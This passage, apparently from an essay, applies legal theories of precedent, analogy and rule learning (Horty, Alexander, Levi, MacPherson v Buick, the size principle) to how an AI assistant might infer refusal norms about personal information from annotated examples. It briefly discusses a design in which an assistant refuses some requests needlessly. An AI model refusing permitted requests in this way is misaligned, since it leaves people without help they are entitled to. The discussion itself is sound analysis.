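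Mullins defends the reason model partly by arguing that reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling, not a kind of distinguishing. A court may distinguish a precedent because the earlier court had authority only over the facts before it. Reinterpretation narrows the earlier court's reason and so takes away some of that authority, which is a good reason to reserve this power for courts that can also overrule. Narrowing is less drastic than overruling, which removes the case altogether. If decision 1 is narrowed, it still ranks P and H together above L, so the assistant still can't give a hostile stranger a listed home address.

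The surrounding cases provide the rest of the defence. Suppose a fourth decision refuses to give out a child's listed home address, with P again as the reason. Mullins suggests treating two cases as related if they rest on the same reason and share at least one factor on the losing side, which here is L. If a court must reinterpret related cases in the same way, it can't narrow decision 1 to P and H, because the asker in the fourth case was not hostile. Nor can it narrow the fourth decision to home addresses of children, because decision 1 did not involve a child. P is the only factor for refusal the two cases share, so the reason has to stay as it is.

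However, Mullins doesn't think this is a strict legal limit, because a strict limit would allow a reason to bind courts beyond the facts of the cases in which they applied it. A court may narrow the two decisions in different ways, but it will have difficulty justifying this on principle, and others may see it as opportunistic.

This is a reasonable defence of courts, which must publish their reasoning and face criticism from other judges and lawyers. It is much less reassuring about a learner that infers for itself which facts mattered in its training examples. Nobody sees most of its reinterpretations, and it can reproduce every recorded outcome while being bound only by the result model. If the examples are stock refusals, only the result model binds the learner from the start, because the annotator gave no reason that the learner could narrow.

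A developer could make up for some of this through the choice of examples. Several refusals that rest on the same reason but differ in their other facts serve the same purpose as related cases, since no single larger reason fits them all. A learner could still explain each example separately, but that would require a more complicated set of rules, which a prior favouring simple rules would make less likely.

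Mullins points out that the power to reinterpret also lets later courts correct reasoning that was too broad. Similarly, an assistant that can narrow an overbroad reason for refusing may over-refuse less. But narrowing a reason for refusing can only make more answers permissible, so a developer mainly concerned about harm could let the learner narrow only its reasons for answering. That can only make more refusals permissible, and the assistant would refuse some requests needlessly.

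### Comparing cases that one would have decided differently

Larry Alexander doubts that judges can compare a new case with a precedent they think was wrongly decided. His *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (2011) compares three models of precedent and concludes that only one is both constraining and coherent. His earlier article *Bad Beginnings* indicates that this is the rule model.

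Suppose a judge believes that anyone, however hostile, should be able to obtain a listed address, and must decide whether a new request is at least as strong a case for refusal as decision 1 was. By the judge's own weights, decision 1 was not a case for refusal. The judge could try to adopt the earlier court's weights, but can't infer them from the outcome. The court may have given too much weight to hostility or too little to public listing, and these mistakes have different consequences for the next case.

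Horty's models avoid this difficulty because the judge only has to compare lists of factors, not weigh them. If a hostile asker wants an *unlisted* home address, the new request has both of the old factors for refusal and none for answering. Every set of weights that supports decision 1 also supports refusal here, as long as each factor still favours the same side. The judge can see this without agreeing with decision 1.

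This seems to me a good reply on coherence, but it gives up a lot of constraint. Even with only four factors, the result model leaves nine of the 16 combinations open, and real disputes contain many more facts in which a reluctant judge can look for a distinction. Mullins acknowledges that the formal limits on distinguishing are weak and that systems of precedent seem to rely on informal ones too. Judges must also agree on which facts count as factors and which side each factor favours, and a judge who disagrees with a precedent may well disagree about that.

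Another reply is that we should judge the constraint on courts over many cases. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) argues that courts mainly build up a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, rather than create and modify rules. Each decision settles little by itself but adds to the ranking, even when it distinguishes an earlier case. This works well if the factors stay the same, but every new factor doubles the number of combinations, so a body of cases can fall behind if new kinds of request arrive faster than decisions about them.

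Alexander's alternative constrains later decisions more. If decision 1 laid down the rule "never give a hostile asker someone's home address", the assistant must also refuse {P,H,A}, whereas both of Horty's models let it either comply or refuse. But if the rule was "never give out a home address", then decision 3 broke it, and a later court could reach decision 3 only by overruling decision 1. Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin accept that their account doesn't allow distinguishing. They consider this a minor drawback because they think the rival accounts can't show that precedents constrain at all. The choice of approach makes no difference for {T,L}, because neither rule mentions a person's movements.

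### When precedents conflict

So far we have assumed that existing decisions are consistent, but decisions by many annotators probably won't be. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, consider a robot that learns norms from people's answers to questionnaires about particular situations, and identify three sources of conflict. People may have different values. One person may decide a borderline case differently on different occasions. The factors may also be too coarse, so two different situations look the same in the data.

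Horty's original test fails if the set of precedents already contains a contradiction, because no new decision can make the set consistent, so the test would forbid every decision. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* by Canavotto examines a repair suggested by Horty, which only forbids a court from adding new contradictions. She proves that at least one outcome is then always permissible, so a court never faces two opposite obligations, however much its precedents conflict.

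She also gives a practical test, under which a proposed decision is impermissible exactly when some precedent conflicts with it and none supports it. A precedent supports the decision if it has the same outcome, its reason is contained in the decision's reason, and its losing side had at least all the factors that the losing side has in the new case.

Suppose decision 1 rested on P, and a second annotator then answers {P,L} because the address is publicly listed. The two annotators have ranked P and L in opposite orders. If {P,L} comes up again, the assistant may refuse, following decision 1, or answer, following the second annotator. But it still has to refuse {P,H,L}. Answering would conflict with decision 1, and the second annotator's decision doesn't support it, because the asker in that case was not hostile.

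When both outcomes are permissible, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that conflicts with fewer precedents and has at least as much support. Her test needs at most two comparisons per precedent, whereas a direct search for new contradictions would involve checking about a million pairs of reasons if each side had ten factors.

Courts can also resolve conflicts between precedents by looking at who decided each case and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about trade secrets. The plaintiff won a case in which they had protected the secret but had also disclosed it to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The defendant won another in which the plaintiff had protected the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deception, but the product could again be reverse-engineered. If a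 new dispute has all four features, the result model requires a decision for the plaintiff because of the first case and for the defendant because of the second. When the facts alone can't settle a dispute like this, common-law courts generally follow the more recent decision of the higher court.

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) also formalizes two reasons for setting a precedent aside completely. A court with the power to overrule it may have done so, or the court that decided it may have been unaware of a binding precedent. Developers could use similar rules. A decision by the staff who write the policy could outrank an annotator's, a later policy could replace an earlier one, and an annotator's decision could lose its force if the annotator had not seen the relevant ruling.

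Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, used 201 American rulings to test several ways of dealing with conflicting precedents. In each ruling, a court decided whether the police had enough suspicion of drug offences to keep holding a driver they had stopped. The courts found enough suspicion in about 62% of the rulings. The researchers described the rulings with 18 factors, all of which favoured the prosecution. In each of 30 trials, they used 80% of the rulings as precedents and predicted the outcomes of the rest. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which count both outcomes equally and reach 1 for perfect predictions.

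| Method | Cases decided | Score on decided cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide only if all applicable precedents agree | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Follow the majority of applicable precedents | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weight precedents by their past reliability | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest (standard machine learning) | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the last column, the researchers filled in "enough suspicion" wherever a method had left a case undecided. The overall scores are too close to give much reason to prefer one method. The more useful result is that the strictest method does considerably better on the cases it decides. Those cases are easier, so disagreement among precedents is a helpful warning that a case is difficult, but the higher score doesn't show better judgement.

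Some of the conflicts arose because the factors were coarse. Courts had found enough suspicion in some cases where the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, but not enough in other cases with that factor and additional ones. According to the written opinions, this was because the factor covered a strong smell of marijuana in some cases and syringes in others. Morello and colleagues expect that recording the strength of such evidence would remove some of the inconsistencies.

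One of the 18 factors is called "Other". An assistant could have a similar factor for any unfamiliar feature that might be concerning, so T would count toward refusal before anyone had examined it. This would leave {T,L} open the first time such a feature came up. But if the assistant had already answered a harmless request with a different unfamiliar feature because the information was publicly listed, that answer would rank public listing above "Other". Under both models, the assistant would then have to answer {T,L}, however dangerous T turned out to be.

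## When is a new danger similar enough to an old one?

None of the assistant's three decisions covers a request to piece together someone's daily movements from public posts ({T,L}). They could support refusing it only by analogy. The closest refusal is decision 1, where a hostile asker wanted a listed home address, so the argument has to be that a timeline of movements is like an address in the ways that matter.

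An earlier decision can serve as an analogy for cases outside its ratio, the rule it laid down. How far the analogy extends depends on the reason for the decision. In English law, for example, someone who kills under threat can't plead duress as a defence to murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the reason is that deliberate killing is unique, the rule gives no support for denying the defence to someone who disables a victim under threat. The similarity between the cases also matters. If people can lawfully consent to a tattoo, a court can easily extend that to decorative branding. Extending consent from boxing to sadomasochism is much harder, because the two share only a broad description and a court has more grounds for telling them apart.

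A court can also decline to extend a decision because it thinks the decision was bad. Common-law judges long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century many people found this rule objectionable. It still protected husbands, but nobody suggested extending it to cohabiting couples.

Schauer (2008), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, argues that following precedent differs from reasoning by analogy. Someone looking for an analogy searches many possible sources for one that helps to make the best decision now. A judge facing an obviously identical precedent must follow it even while disagreeing with it. Schauer is right, so the three decisions can give the assistant a reason to refuse the timeline, but they can't require it to refuse.

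### From a mail coach to a motor car

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) uses the law on dangerous products to show how courts extend decisions to new things over several decades. The story starts with the English case *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), in which a mail coach broke down and injured its driver. As Goldberg and Zipursky recount, Wright had contracted with the Postmaster General to provide the coach but had no contract with the driver, and the driver lost his suit. Lawyers took the case to mean that a supplier of defective goods is liable only to the person who contracted for them, a requirement called privity of contract.

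Ten years later, in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), New York's highest court made an exception. CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law* reprints much of the judgment. A dealer had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labeled as extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. The jar passed through two other dealers before Mary Ann Thomas took some of the belladonna and became dangerously ill.

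The court let her recover damages but kept the general rule. It accepted that the builder of a defective wagon would not be liable to someone who hired it from a later owner and was hurt when it overturned. A blacksmith who shod a horse badly would also not be liable to a rider who had hired it. The judges thought poison under a false label was different because it put human life in "imminent danger". The danger also fell on a later customer, since the dealer who bought the jar would not use it himself.

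Later courts treated this exception as a category of "inherently dangerous" articles and decided one item at a time what belonged in it. These are the main New York decisions before 1916:

| Year | Article | What happened | Could the injured person recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Poison labelled as medicine | Poisoned a later buyer | Yes |
| 1870 | Balance wheel for a circular saw | Broke after five years, when the buyer had leased out the machinery | No |
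| 1873 | Steam boiler | Exploded after the buyer had tested and accepted it | No |
| 1882 | 90-foot scaffold | Collapsed under a painter's workmen | Yes |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Exploded and cost the claimant an eye | Yes, if a jury found negligence |
| 1909 | Coffee urn | Exploded, killing one person and scalding two | Yes, in principle |

In *Statler v. George Ray*, Judge Hiscock described a coffee urn that was perhaps three or four feet high and failed on practically its first use. The court reversed the judgment but accepted that the maker of such an urn could owe a duty to the people around it.

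It is hard to see why an urn of hot water should be inherently dangerous when a steam boiler is not. A scaffold is dangerous only if it is badly built. *The Law as a Learning System* (Rissland and Collins, 1986) observes that courts were stretching the category of inherently dangerous things to include things dangerous only if defective, while still denying that such things belonged there. English courts had similar trouble. In 1851 they found the seller of a lamp that exploded not liable, but in 1869 they found a chemist liable for a harmful hair wash.

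By 1915 the category of inherently dangerous things had become slightly absurd. A federal appeals court, rejecting a claim about a defective Cadillac, put bottles of aerated water in that category with poisons, dynamite and torpedoes. It grouped cars with tables, chairs and mirrors, which it considered dangerous only if badly made or installed.

The following year, New York's highest court considered a similar claim. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and it collapsed when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it. The two sides disagreed about whether a car belonged in the category of inherently dangerous things. MacPherson's lawyer said it did because it was driven by explosive gases, while Buick's lawyer said it did not, whatever the state of its wheels.

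Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority in the Court of Appeals of New York's *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), dismissed such distinctions as "verbal niceties". He went back over the earlier cases and drew out a principle. A manufacturer must take care in making a thing, whoever bought it, if three conditions hold:

- the thing will probably endanger life or limb if carelessly made
- the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it
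- they will use it without new tests

A car designed to go 50 miles an hour clearly met the first condition. It also had seats for three, and the buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. Cardozo pointed out that Buick claimed to owe a duty only to the dealer, the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. The 1852 court had made the same point about the dealer who bought the poison.

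The principle explains the awkward decisions better than the category did, because the relevant facts have nothing to do with whether boilers or wheels are inherently dangerous. The buyer of the boiler had tested it, and the manufacturer knew its own test would not be the last. The buyer of the balance wheel knew about the defect and accepted the risk to save money, and the wheel lasted five years, so it can hardly have posed an imminent danger.

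Cardozo also found support in landlord law. Someone who lets a dilapidated house isn't normally liable to the tenant's guests, because the tenant has the duty to repair it. But someone who lets a building for immediate use as a place of public entertainment can be liable to the public, because nobody is going to fix the danger before they come in. Although a theatre doesn't look much like a car, they are alike for this purpose because nobody is expected to fix a defect in either one before it puts people at risk.

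Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He thought the exceptions covered only articles that are dangerous in ordinary use, and that the decision went further than any of the court's earlier ones. He was right that the earlier outcomes did not force the majority's step. A court could have continued adding items to the list, or left cars off it. Cardozo conceded that some of the contrasts drawn in 1852 might no longer hold, and the wagon was surely one of them. His principle also had limits, because he left open whether the maker of the wheel would have been liable.

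Privity also survived in other parts of the law. In 1923 the same court rejected a claim by a woman who had bitten on a nail in a slice of cake, because her employer had bought the cake. Her claim relied on the implied warranty that comes with a sale, which still depended on a contract. In 1927 the court followed this decision and reversed an award to a 14-month-old child hurt by glass in milk that her mother had bought.

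### What guides the comparison?

Levi thought all this was normal. On his account, a judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule implicit in the earlier one, and applies it to the later one. Judges gradually form a category, then sort new items into or out of it as if it were fixed, and finally abandon it when the sorting stops making sense. This describes well how the courts got from belladonna to Buicks, but a judge in 1909 couldn't have used it to decide about the coffee urn. As Stevens (2018) notes in *Reasoning by Precedent*, Levi leaves it to each judge to determine what is similar.

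In 1993, Cass Sunstein explained why judges might prefer analogies to theories. Judges can agree that the seller of mislabelled poison should pay even if they disagree about the purpose of liability, which one may see as deterring carelessness and another as compensating the victim. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and it helps a court with many members decide cases. People are also often more confident about particular cases than about any theory that would explain them.

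Such agreements are least useful for new kinds of harm, because the unstated theories behind them give different answers there. Two annotators with different objections to giving out an address may agree about thousands of such requests, then disagree about the timeline. In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander complains that on Sunstein's account "we somehow just grasp" which cases are the same.

Scott Brewer (1996) argues that an analogy depends on a rule. The judge infers the rule from the example, then checks that it has a good rationale and gives acceptable results in other cases before applying it. Suppose a judge in 1916 infers from *Thomas v Winchester* that makers are liable only for things whose normal function is to injure. The scaffold refutes this, because its maker was liable even though scaffolds are not meant to injure. The judge then tries "things that are dangerous if carelessly made",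 but the boiler was one of those and its maker was not liable.

*Legal Reasoning*, a Harvard teaching page, sets out the form of an argument that two cases are *not* analogous, which we can fill in with the scaffold and the boiler:

1. The scaffold and the boiler are both dangerous if carelessly made.
2. People used the scaffold without new tests, whereas the buyer tested the boiler.
3. The maker of the scaffold owed a duty to people who had no contract with him.
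4. Being dangerous if carelessly made leads to such a duty only when people will use the thing without new tests.
5. So the scaffold case gives insufficient ground for a duty in the boiler case.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is a rule. Brewer accepts this, so some theorists wonder whether his theory is about analogy at all.

Weinreb, in *Legal Reason*, takes the opposite view, that analogy is what distinguishes legal reasoning and that it doesn't need a general rule behind it. One of his examples is an 1896 New York case about a passenger whose money was stolen from his steamboat cabin. Innkeepers were strictly liable for such thefts, but railway companies were not strictly liable for thefts from sleeping cars. The court thought a steamboat with private cabins was more like an inn. Weinreb thinks judges can see this from experience, much as a gardener can tell what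 is wrong with a plant. *Legal Reasoning* gives a milder version, in which a court spends some time comparing a new accident with cases inside and outside a rule before it says what the rule is for.

Stevens makes a good objection to Weinreb. Even if a judge's intuitions about similarity come from experience, that experience need not be legal. The intuitions may just as well come from the judge's politics, prejudices or mood, and the judge may be unable to tell which.

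### Similar in which respects?

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin generalize this objection in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008). Any two cases have countless similarities and differences. If a judge picks out the important similarities by intuition, the earlier case doesn't constrain the judge. If the judge uses a rule or a moral judgment to pick them out, that rule or judgment determines the outcome, and the similarity adds nothing.

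Stevens uses an example to show how little similarity alone settles about which cases to treat alike. A cruel parent rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for cleaning hers, and says this is consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, likewise regards the maxim "treat like cases alike" as close to a tautology until someone specifies what makes cases alike.

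Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem is a mathematical version of this point. Each of the 65,536 possible norms for the four original factors can be treated as a category containing whichever of the 16 kinds of request it refuses. Any two different kinds then appear together in exactly 2¹⁴ = 16,384 categories. If all categories count equally, a request for a listed home address is therefore no more like the same request from a hostile asker than it is like a request with none of the factors. One pair can be more alike than another only if some categories count more than others.

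Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, replies that rule-based accounts face a parallel problem. Comparing cases requires choosing a similarity metric, a measure of how much each shared feature counts. Readers who extract a rule from a judgment must likewise choose one meaning from many, as the arguments about the breadth of *Donoghue v Stevenson* show. If rule theorists may rely on a practical skill of interpretation that nobody can fully describe, defenders of analogy may rely on a skill of comparison. A skill can have standards of success even if the person who has it can't describe it, as with catching a ball.

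This reply works against anyone who thinks that rules avoid the problem, but it doesn't solve the problem. A judge who makes a bad comparison may never find out, unlike a fielder, who knows at once whether he has caught the ball.

Schauer and Barbara Spellman offer a partial answer in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, arguing that people perceive similarities through their knowledge and training, so lawyers notice resemblances that matter in law. That would explain why lawyers often agree about an analogy without stating a rule. But training can also preserve an old mistake. The federal judges who grouped cars with chairs in 1915 were experts, and the category they had learned contributed to their error.

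Alexander and Sherwin are right, then, that a similarity can't justify a decision by itself. But their dilemma assumes that only a complete rule or a fresh moral judgment can determine which similarities matter, when a reason can do so too. The reason "Nobody will check this before it hurts someone" connected cars with scaffolds and theatres, but it didn't settle how probable the danger had to be or whether the maker of a part was liable. Cardozo needed the earlier cases to see how much weight courts had given that reason, and he was not free to ignore the boiler case.

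Analogies are useful even if this argument fails. Many judges with different values apply the same scattered body of law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that giving some weight to close analogies makes their decisions easier to predict. This works only if the judges largely agree about which values matter. Stevens adds that comparing whole cases helps judges notice the strongest argument for following a precedent and possible grounds for distinguishing it. Even Sherwin, who doubts that analogy is otherwise defensible, thinks searching old cases for similar facts gives judges a wider view of what a proposed rule would do.

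### Small steps from settled duties

In the late 1970s the House of Lords adopted a general test for when one person owes another a duty of care. The test began by presuming a duty wherever a person could foresee harm to someone closely enough connected to them. Claims multiplied, especially for purely financial losses, the judges grew uneasy, and the English courts partly retreated from the principle.

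In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in another after seeing audited accounts that showed a profit. It sued the auditors, alleging that there had been a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty, because the audit was meant to let shareholders supervise the company, not to advise people who might buy its shares. Lord Bridge mentioned three requirements for a duty: the harm must be foreseeable, the relationship must be close enough, and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. He also called such phrases little more than labels, and preferred to develop the law step by step, by analogy with established categories.

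For years afterwards, many courts still applied the three requirements as a test in every case. The Supreme Court corrected them in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Police officers in Huddersfield had tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street, and the struggling men had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail woman of 76. The Court of Appeal had rejected her claim, partly because it did not think a duty on the police would be fair, just and reasonable. The Supreme Court found in her favour. Lord Reed explained that people who carelessly injure others by their own actions already owe a duty, and the police are no exception, so the court did not have to decide whether to recognise a new one.

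On Lord Reed's approach, a court first asks whether existing law already covers the situation. If it does not, the court must look to the closest established categories and weigh the reasons for and against extending them. This is roughly the use of analogy that survives the sceptical objection. The court learns from settled cases which reasons have counted and how far, but it still has to decide whether those reasons apply.

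A court that extends liability only in small steps is cautious about creating liability, but not necessarily about harm. If it declines to take the next step, the injured person goes without compensation. Similarly, an assistant that extended its refusals only in small steps would answer any request far enough from everything it had learned to refuse, even a dangerous one.

### Choosing the features first

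Rissland and Collins treated the New York cases as training examples for a learning program. Their algorithm, candidate elimination, tracks the narrowest and the broadest descriptions that fit the cases so far. A case in which the maker is liable broadens the narrowest description, and one in which the maker is not liable narrows the broadest. If the method succeeds, the two descriptions eventually converge on the correct rule.

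The program needs a set of features before it can start. If its only feature is whether an article does harm in normal use, the scaffold and the boiler have the same description but opposite outcomes, so no rule fits both. With Cardozo's three conditions as the features, a single rule fits all six earlier decisions and also covers the car. But Cardozo chose those features after seeing the outcomes, and the rule "poison, or anything that reached the court after 1880" also fits all six decisions and covers the car. His features are better because they help explain why people get hurt.

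Rissland and Collins recognize that law differs from the usual learning problem because courts revise the vocabulary and the rule together. However, they mistakenly attribute the Cadillac decision to the New York court and conclude that the court relabelled the car from a negative example to a positive one. A federal court decided that case, so the two labels came from different sources, as conflicting labels in a safety data set often do.

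The same dependence appears if a learner measures similarity directly. A common method, nearest neighbour, copies the outcome of the closest past case. Write xᵢ = 1 if request x has feature i and 0 if not, and give each feature a positive weight wᵢ. The distance between two requests is then

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

so that only the features on which they differ add to it. The table shows how far each of the three decisions is from {T,L}. In the last column, a single feature W, "shows where to find the person", replaces both P (a private home address) and T.

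| Decision | P and T as separate features | W in place of P and T |
|---|---|---|
| 1: {P,H,L}, refused | w_P + w_H + w_T | w_H |
| 2: {L}, answered | w_T | w_W |
| 3: {P,A}, answered | w_P + w_L + w_A + w_T | w_L + w_A |

With P and T as separate features, decision 2 is always the closest, whatever the weights, so the learner hands over the timeline. With W, the learner refuses if the asker's hostility (H) counts for less than whether the information shows where to find someone, as long as decision 3 isn't closer still. Whoever replaced P and T with W had already decided that a timeline is like an address in the way that matters.

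A language model learns its own features from large amounts of text instead of being given such a list. That gives it something like the trained perception that Schauer and Spellman describe, and it may well have learned that stalkers use both addresses and timelines. But its features also reflect how people write. A model that has come to associate refusal with words such as "inject" will represent a harmless database query as closer to an attack than a politely worded request for someone's movements is.

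## How broad a rule do a few examples support?

Even a learner that knows which features matter has to decide how broadly a rule applies. Suppose an annotator has refused three requests, each involving both a private home address and a hostile asker. The refusals fit a narrow rule, "refuse if both are present", and a broad one, "refuse if either is present". Experiments suggest that people choose between such rules partly by judging which one would have made that sample of examples more likely.

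### Small rules and coincidences

The four original factors give 16 kinds of request. The narrow rule covers 4 of them and the broad rule covers 12. If the annotator picked each example at random from the kinds that the rule covers, any given kind would come up with probability 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one. For three examples the ratio is

(1/4)³ / (1/12)³ = 3³ = 27

so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1. A learner who started with even odds would now give the narrow rule a probability of 96%. One who started out thinking the broad rule ten times as likely would give the narrow rule 73%.

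Under what psychologists call the size principle, examples most strongly support the narrowest rule that fits them, and each new example that fits multiplies that rule's advantage. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls a number below 6 on all 12 rolls. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to.

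An answered request can be far more informative than another refusal. In decision 3, the assistant gave a home address to someone who had to serve court papers ({P,A}), which rules out the broad rule. But people often have to learn rules without such examples, because parents and teachers mostly object to what is wrong and rarely list what is fine.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why people tend to read moral rules narrowly. "Don't break promises" covers only the promises I break myself, while "don't let promises be broken" also covers those I fail to stop others from breaking. A child whose parents object only to the child's own broken promises has good reason to infer the narrower rule, even if nobody explains that it stops there. Other researchers had attributed such distinctions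 to emotion or to an innate moral grammar.

In their experiments, participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not merely allowing it. Under the size principle, one example is fairly weak evidence for this narrower rule. If a rule that also prohibited allowing the outcome covered three times as many cases, a single violation would favour the narrower rule by only 3 to 1. The participants probably also expected rules to be about what people do.

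Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people learn this expectation from the other rules they know. Such a belief about what rules are usually like is called an overhypothesis. They tested the idea in three studies:

- Participants first learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also prohibited allowing it. Those who had learned the wider kind were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing something.
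- Participants learned either one or three of the wider rules. Three had more effect than one.
- Participants read examples of laws that punish only intentional acts or of laws that punish accidents too. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

A small calculation gives an idea of how quickly this could work. Suppose a learner starts by considering every possible share of rules that prohibit allowing an outcome equally likely. After it sees n rules that all prohibit this, the chance that the next rule does too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 67% after one rule and 80% after three. The learner then sees someone violate a new rule by intentionally causing the outcome, which favours the narrower reading by 3 to 1. If the learner had seen one earlier rule, it now considers the narrower reading more likely (60%), but if it had seen three, it considers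 the wider reading more likely (57%).

An assistant might form similar expectations. If it saw refusals to give indirect help with weapons and drugs, it could come to expect a norm about personal information to cover indirect help too, such as piecing together someone's daily movements from public posts (T), even if no example about personal information mentioned it.

May has two reservations about Nichols's theory. The first is that many of the wrongs people do each other are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle allows for this, since one violation that only the wide rule covers is enough to exclude the narrow one. The second reservation is harder to answer. A child learns mainly from what parents or society treat as a violation, and that isn't necessarily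 a good guide to ethics. An assistant that learns from annotators has the same problem, because the size principle can at best identify the rule the annotators follow.

### Hibbles and Glerks

Unlike the experiments on doing and allowing, *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) varied the relative size of the two rules. The 480 adult participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, some called Hibbles and some called Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking the rule. They had to decide whether the rule also applied to the other group and to a visitor from elsewhere.

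If the group makes up 20% of the island, a rule for everyone covers five times as many islanders as a rule for that group alone. Four violations drawn at random would then favour the narrow rule by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. The table compares this calculation with the share of usable answers that applied the rule only to the group. In the last row, the whole island belonged to one group.

| Group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule, from even odds | Narrow answers |
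|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 43% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 19% |

The answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the calculation implies. A simple habit of tying rules to groups can't explain the shift, because both groups dressed alike in every version. Partington and colleagues also compared the answers with a Bayesian model that had no initial preference, and found that people chose broad rules more often than the model did.

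I doubt that a preference for broad rules is the whole explanation. The last row suggests a preference of roughly four to one, since 81% of those answers extended the rule to at least one outsider. With that as the prior, the size principle still predicts about 99% narrow answers in the first row and 80% in the second. Some participants may have been guessing, and the pattern of answers made no sense in 12% of the trials. Others may have doubted that the four examples were a random sample, since someone who picks out four Glerks in a row may have a reason for choosing Glerks.

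In a second study, of 120 children, the 7- and 8-year-olds also responded to the proportions, but the 5- and 6-year-olds applied the rule broadly regardless of them.

### Who chose the examples?

The 27 to 1 ratio depends on the annotator having picked the examples from the requests the rule covers. Suppose instead that users send requests for their own reasons and the annotator labels whatever arrives. If a request of kind x arrives with probability p(x) and both rules require refusing it, the chance of receiving and refusing it is p(x) under either rule, so the ratio is 1. Such refusals therefore leave the learner's prior odds between the two rules unchanged, however many it sees.

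In an intermediate case, half the examples come from inside the rule and half arrive independently of it. If all 16 kinds were equally common, each refusal would favour the narrow rule by about 2.1 to 1, and three refusals together would favour it by about 10 to 1.

A developer might also collect requests as they arrive but save only the refused ones. These are again a sample from inside the rule, so the size principle applies. If the developer saves the answered requests too, the learner no longer has to rely on coincidences, because a single answered request that involves P without H eliminates the broad rule.

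The same reasoning applies to harms that are missing from the examples. Suppose that timelines of people's movements would make up 5% of the requests that a broad privacy norm covers. Sixty refusals drawn from that norm would include no timeline only about 5% of the time, so the absence of timelines would favour, by about 22 to 1, a norm that leaves them out. But if nobody was asking for timelines when the developer collected the data, neither norm could have produced an example with one, and their absence is not evidence for either norm. Many unseen harms will be like this, and a learner that applies the size principle anyway will be far too confident that they fall outside the rule.

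People seem to consider why someone chose the examples. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice with only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions.

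Neither pair of rules logically implies anything about the green barn. But a knowledgeable teacher who is trying to be informative would have little reason to list two permitted barns if all four were permitted. Nichols and Gaus had found the same effect in *Unspoken Rules* in 2018, along with a general tendency to assume that an act is permitted, which weakened when the act could be harmful.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no comparable step. Its loss, the quantity that training lowers, scores only the replies and ignores how likely each request was. A broad rule and a narrow rule that produce the same replies to the training requests have the same loss. How broad a rule the model learns must therefore depend on its earlier training, on which rule training finds more easily, and on the requests in the data set.

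### Disputes near the boundary

Courts don't see a random sample of disputes either. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that people settle the clear ones. Suppose a claim is worth £100,000 and a settlement would save the two sides £40,000 in legal costs between them. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is p, and the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is q. Some settlement leaves both better off unless

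p − q > 40,000 / 100,000 = 0.4

so they go to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by over 40 percentage points. If the facts are far from the legal standard, both sides can see who would win. Close to the standard, small misjudgements can open up a gap that large, so the disputes that reach judgment cluster there. Priest and Klein predicted that, when both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs would win close to half of these trials.

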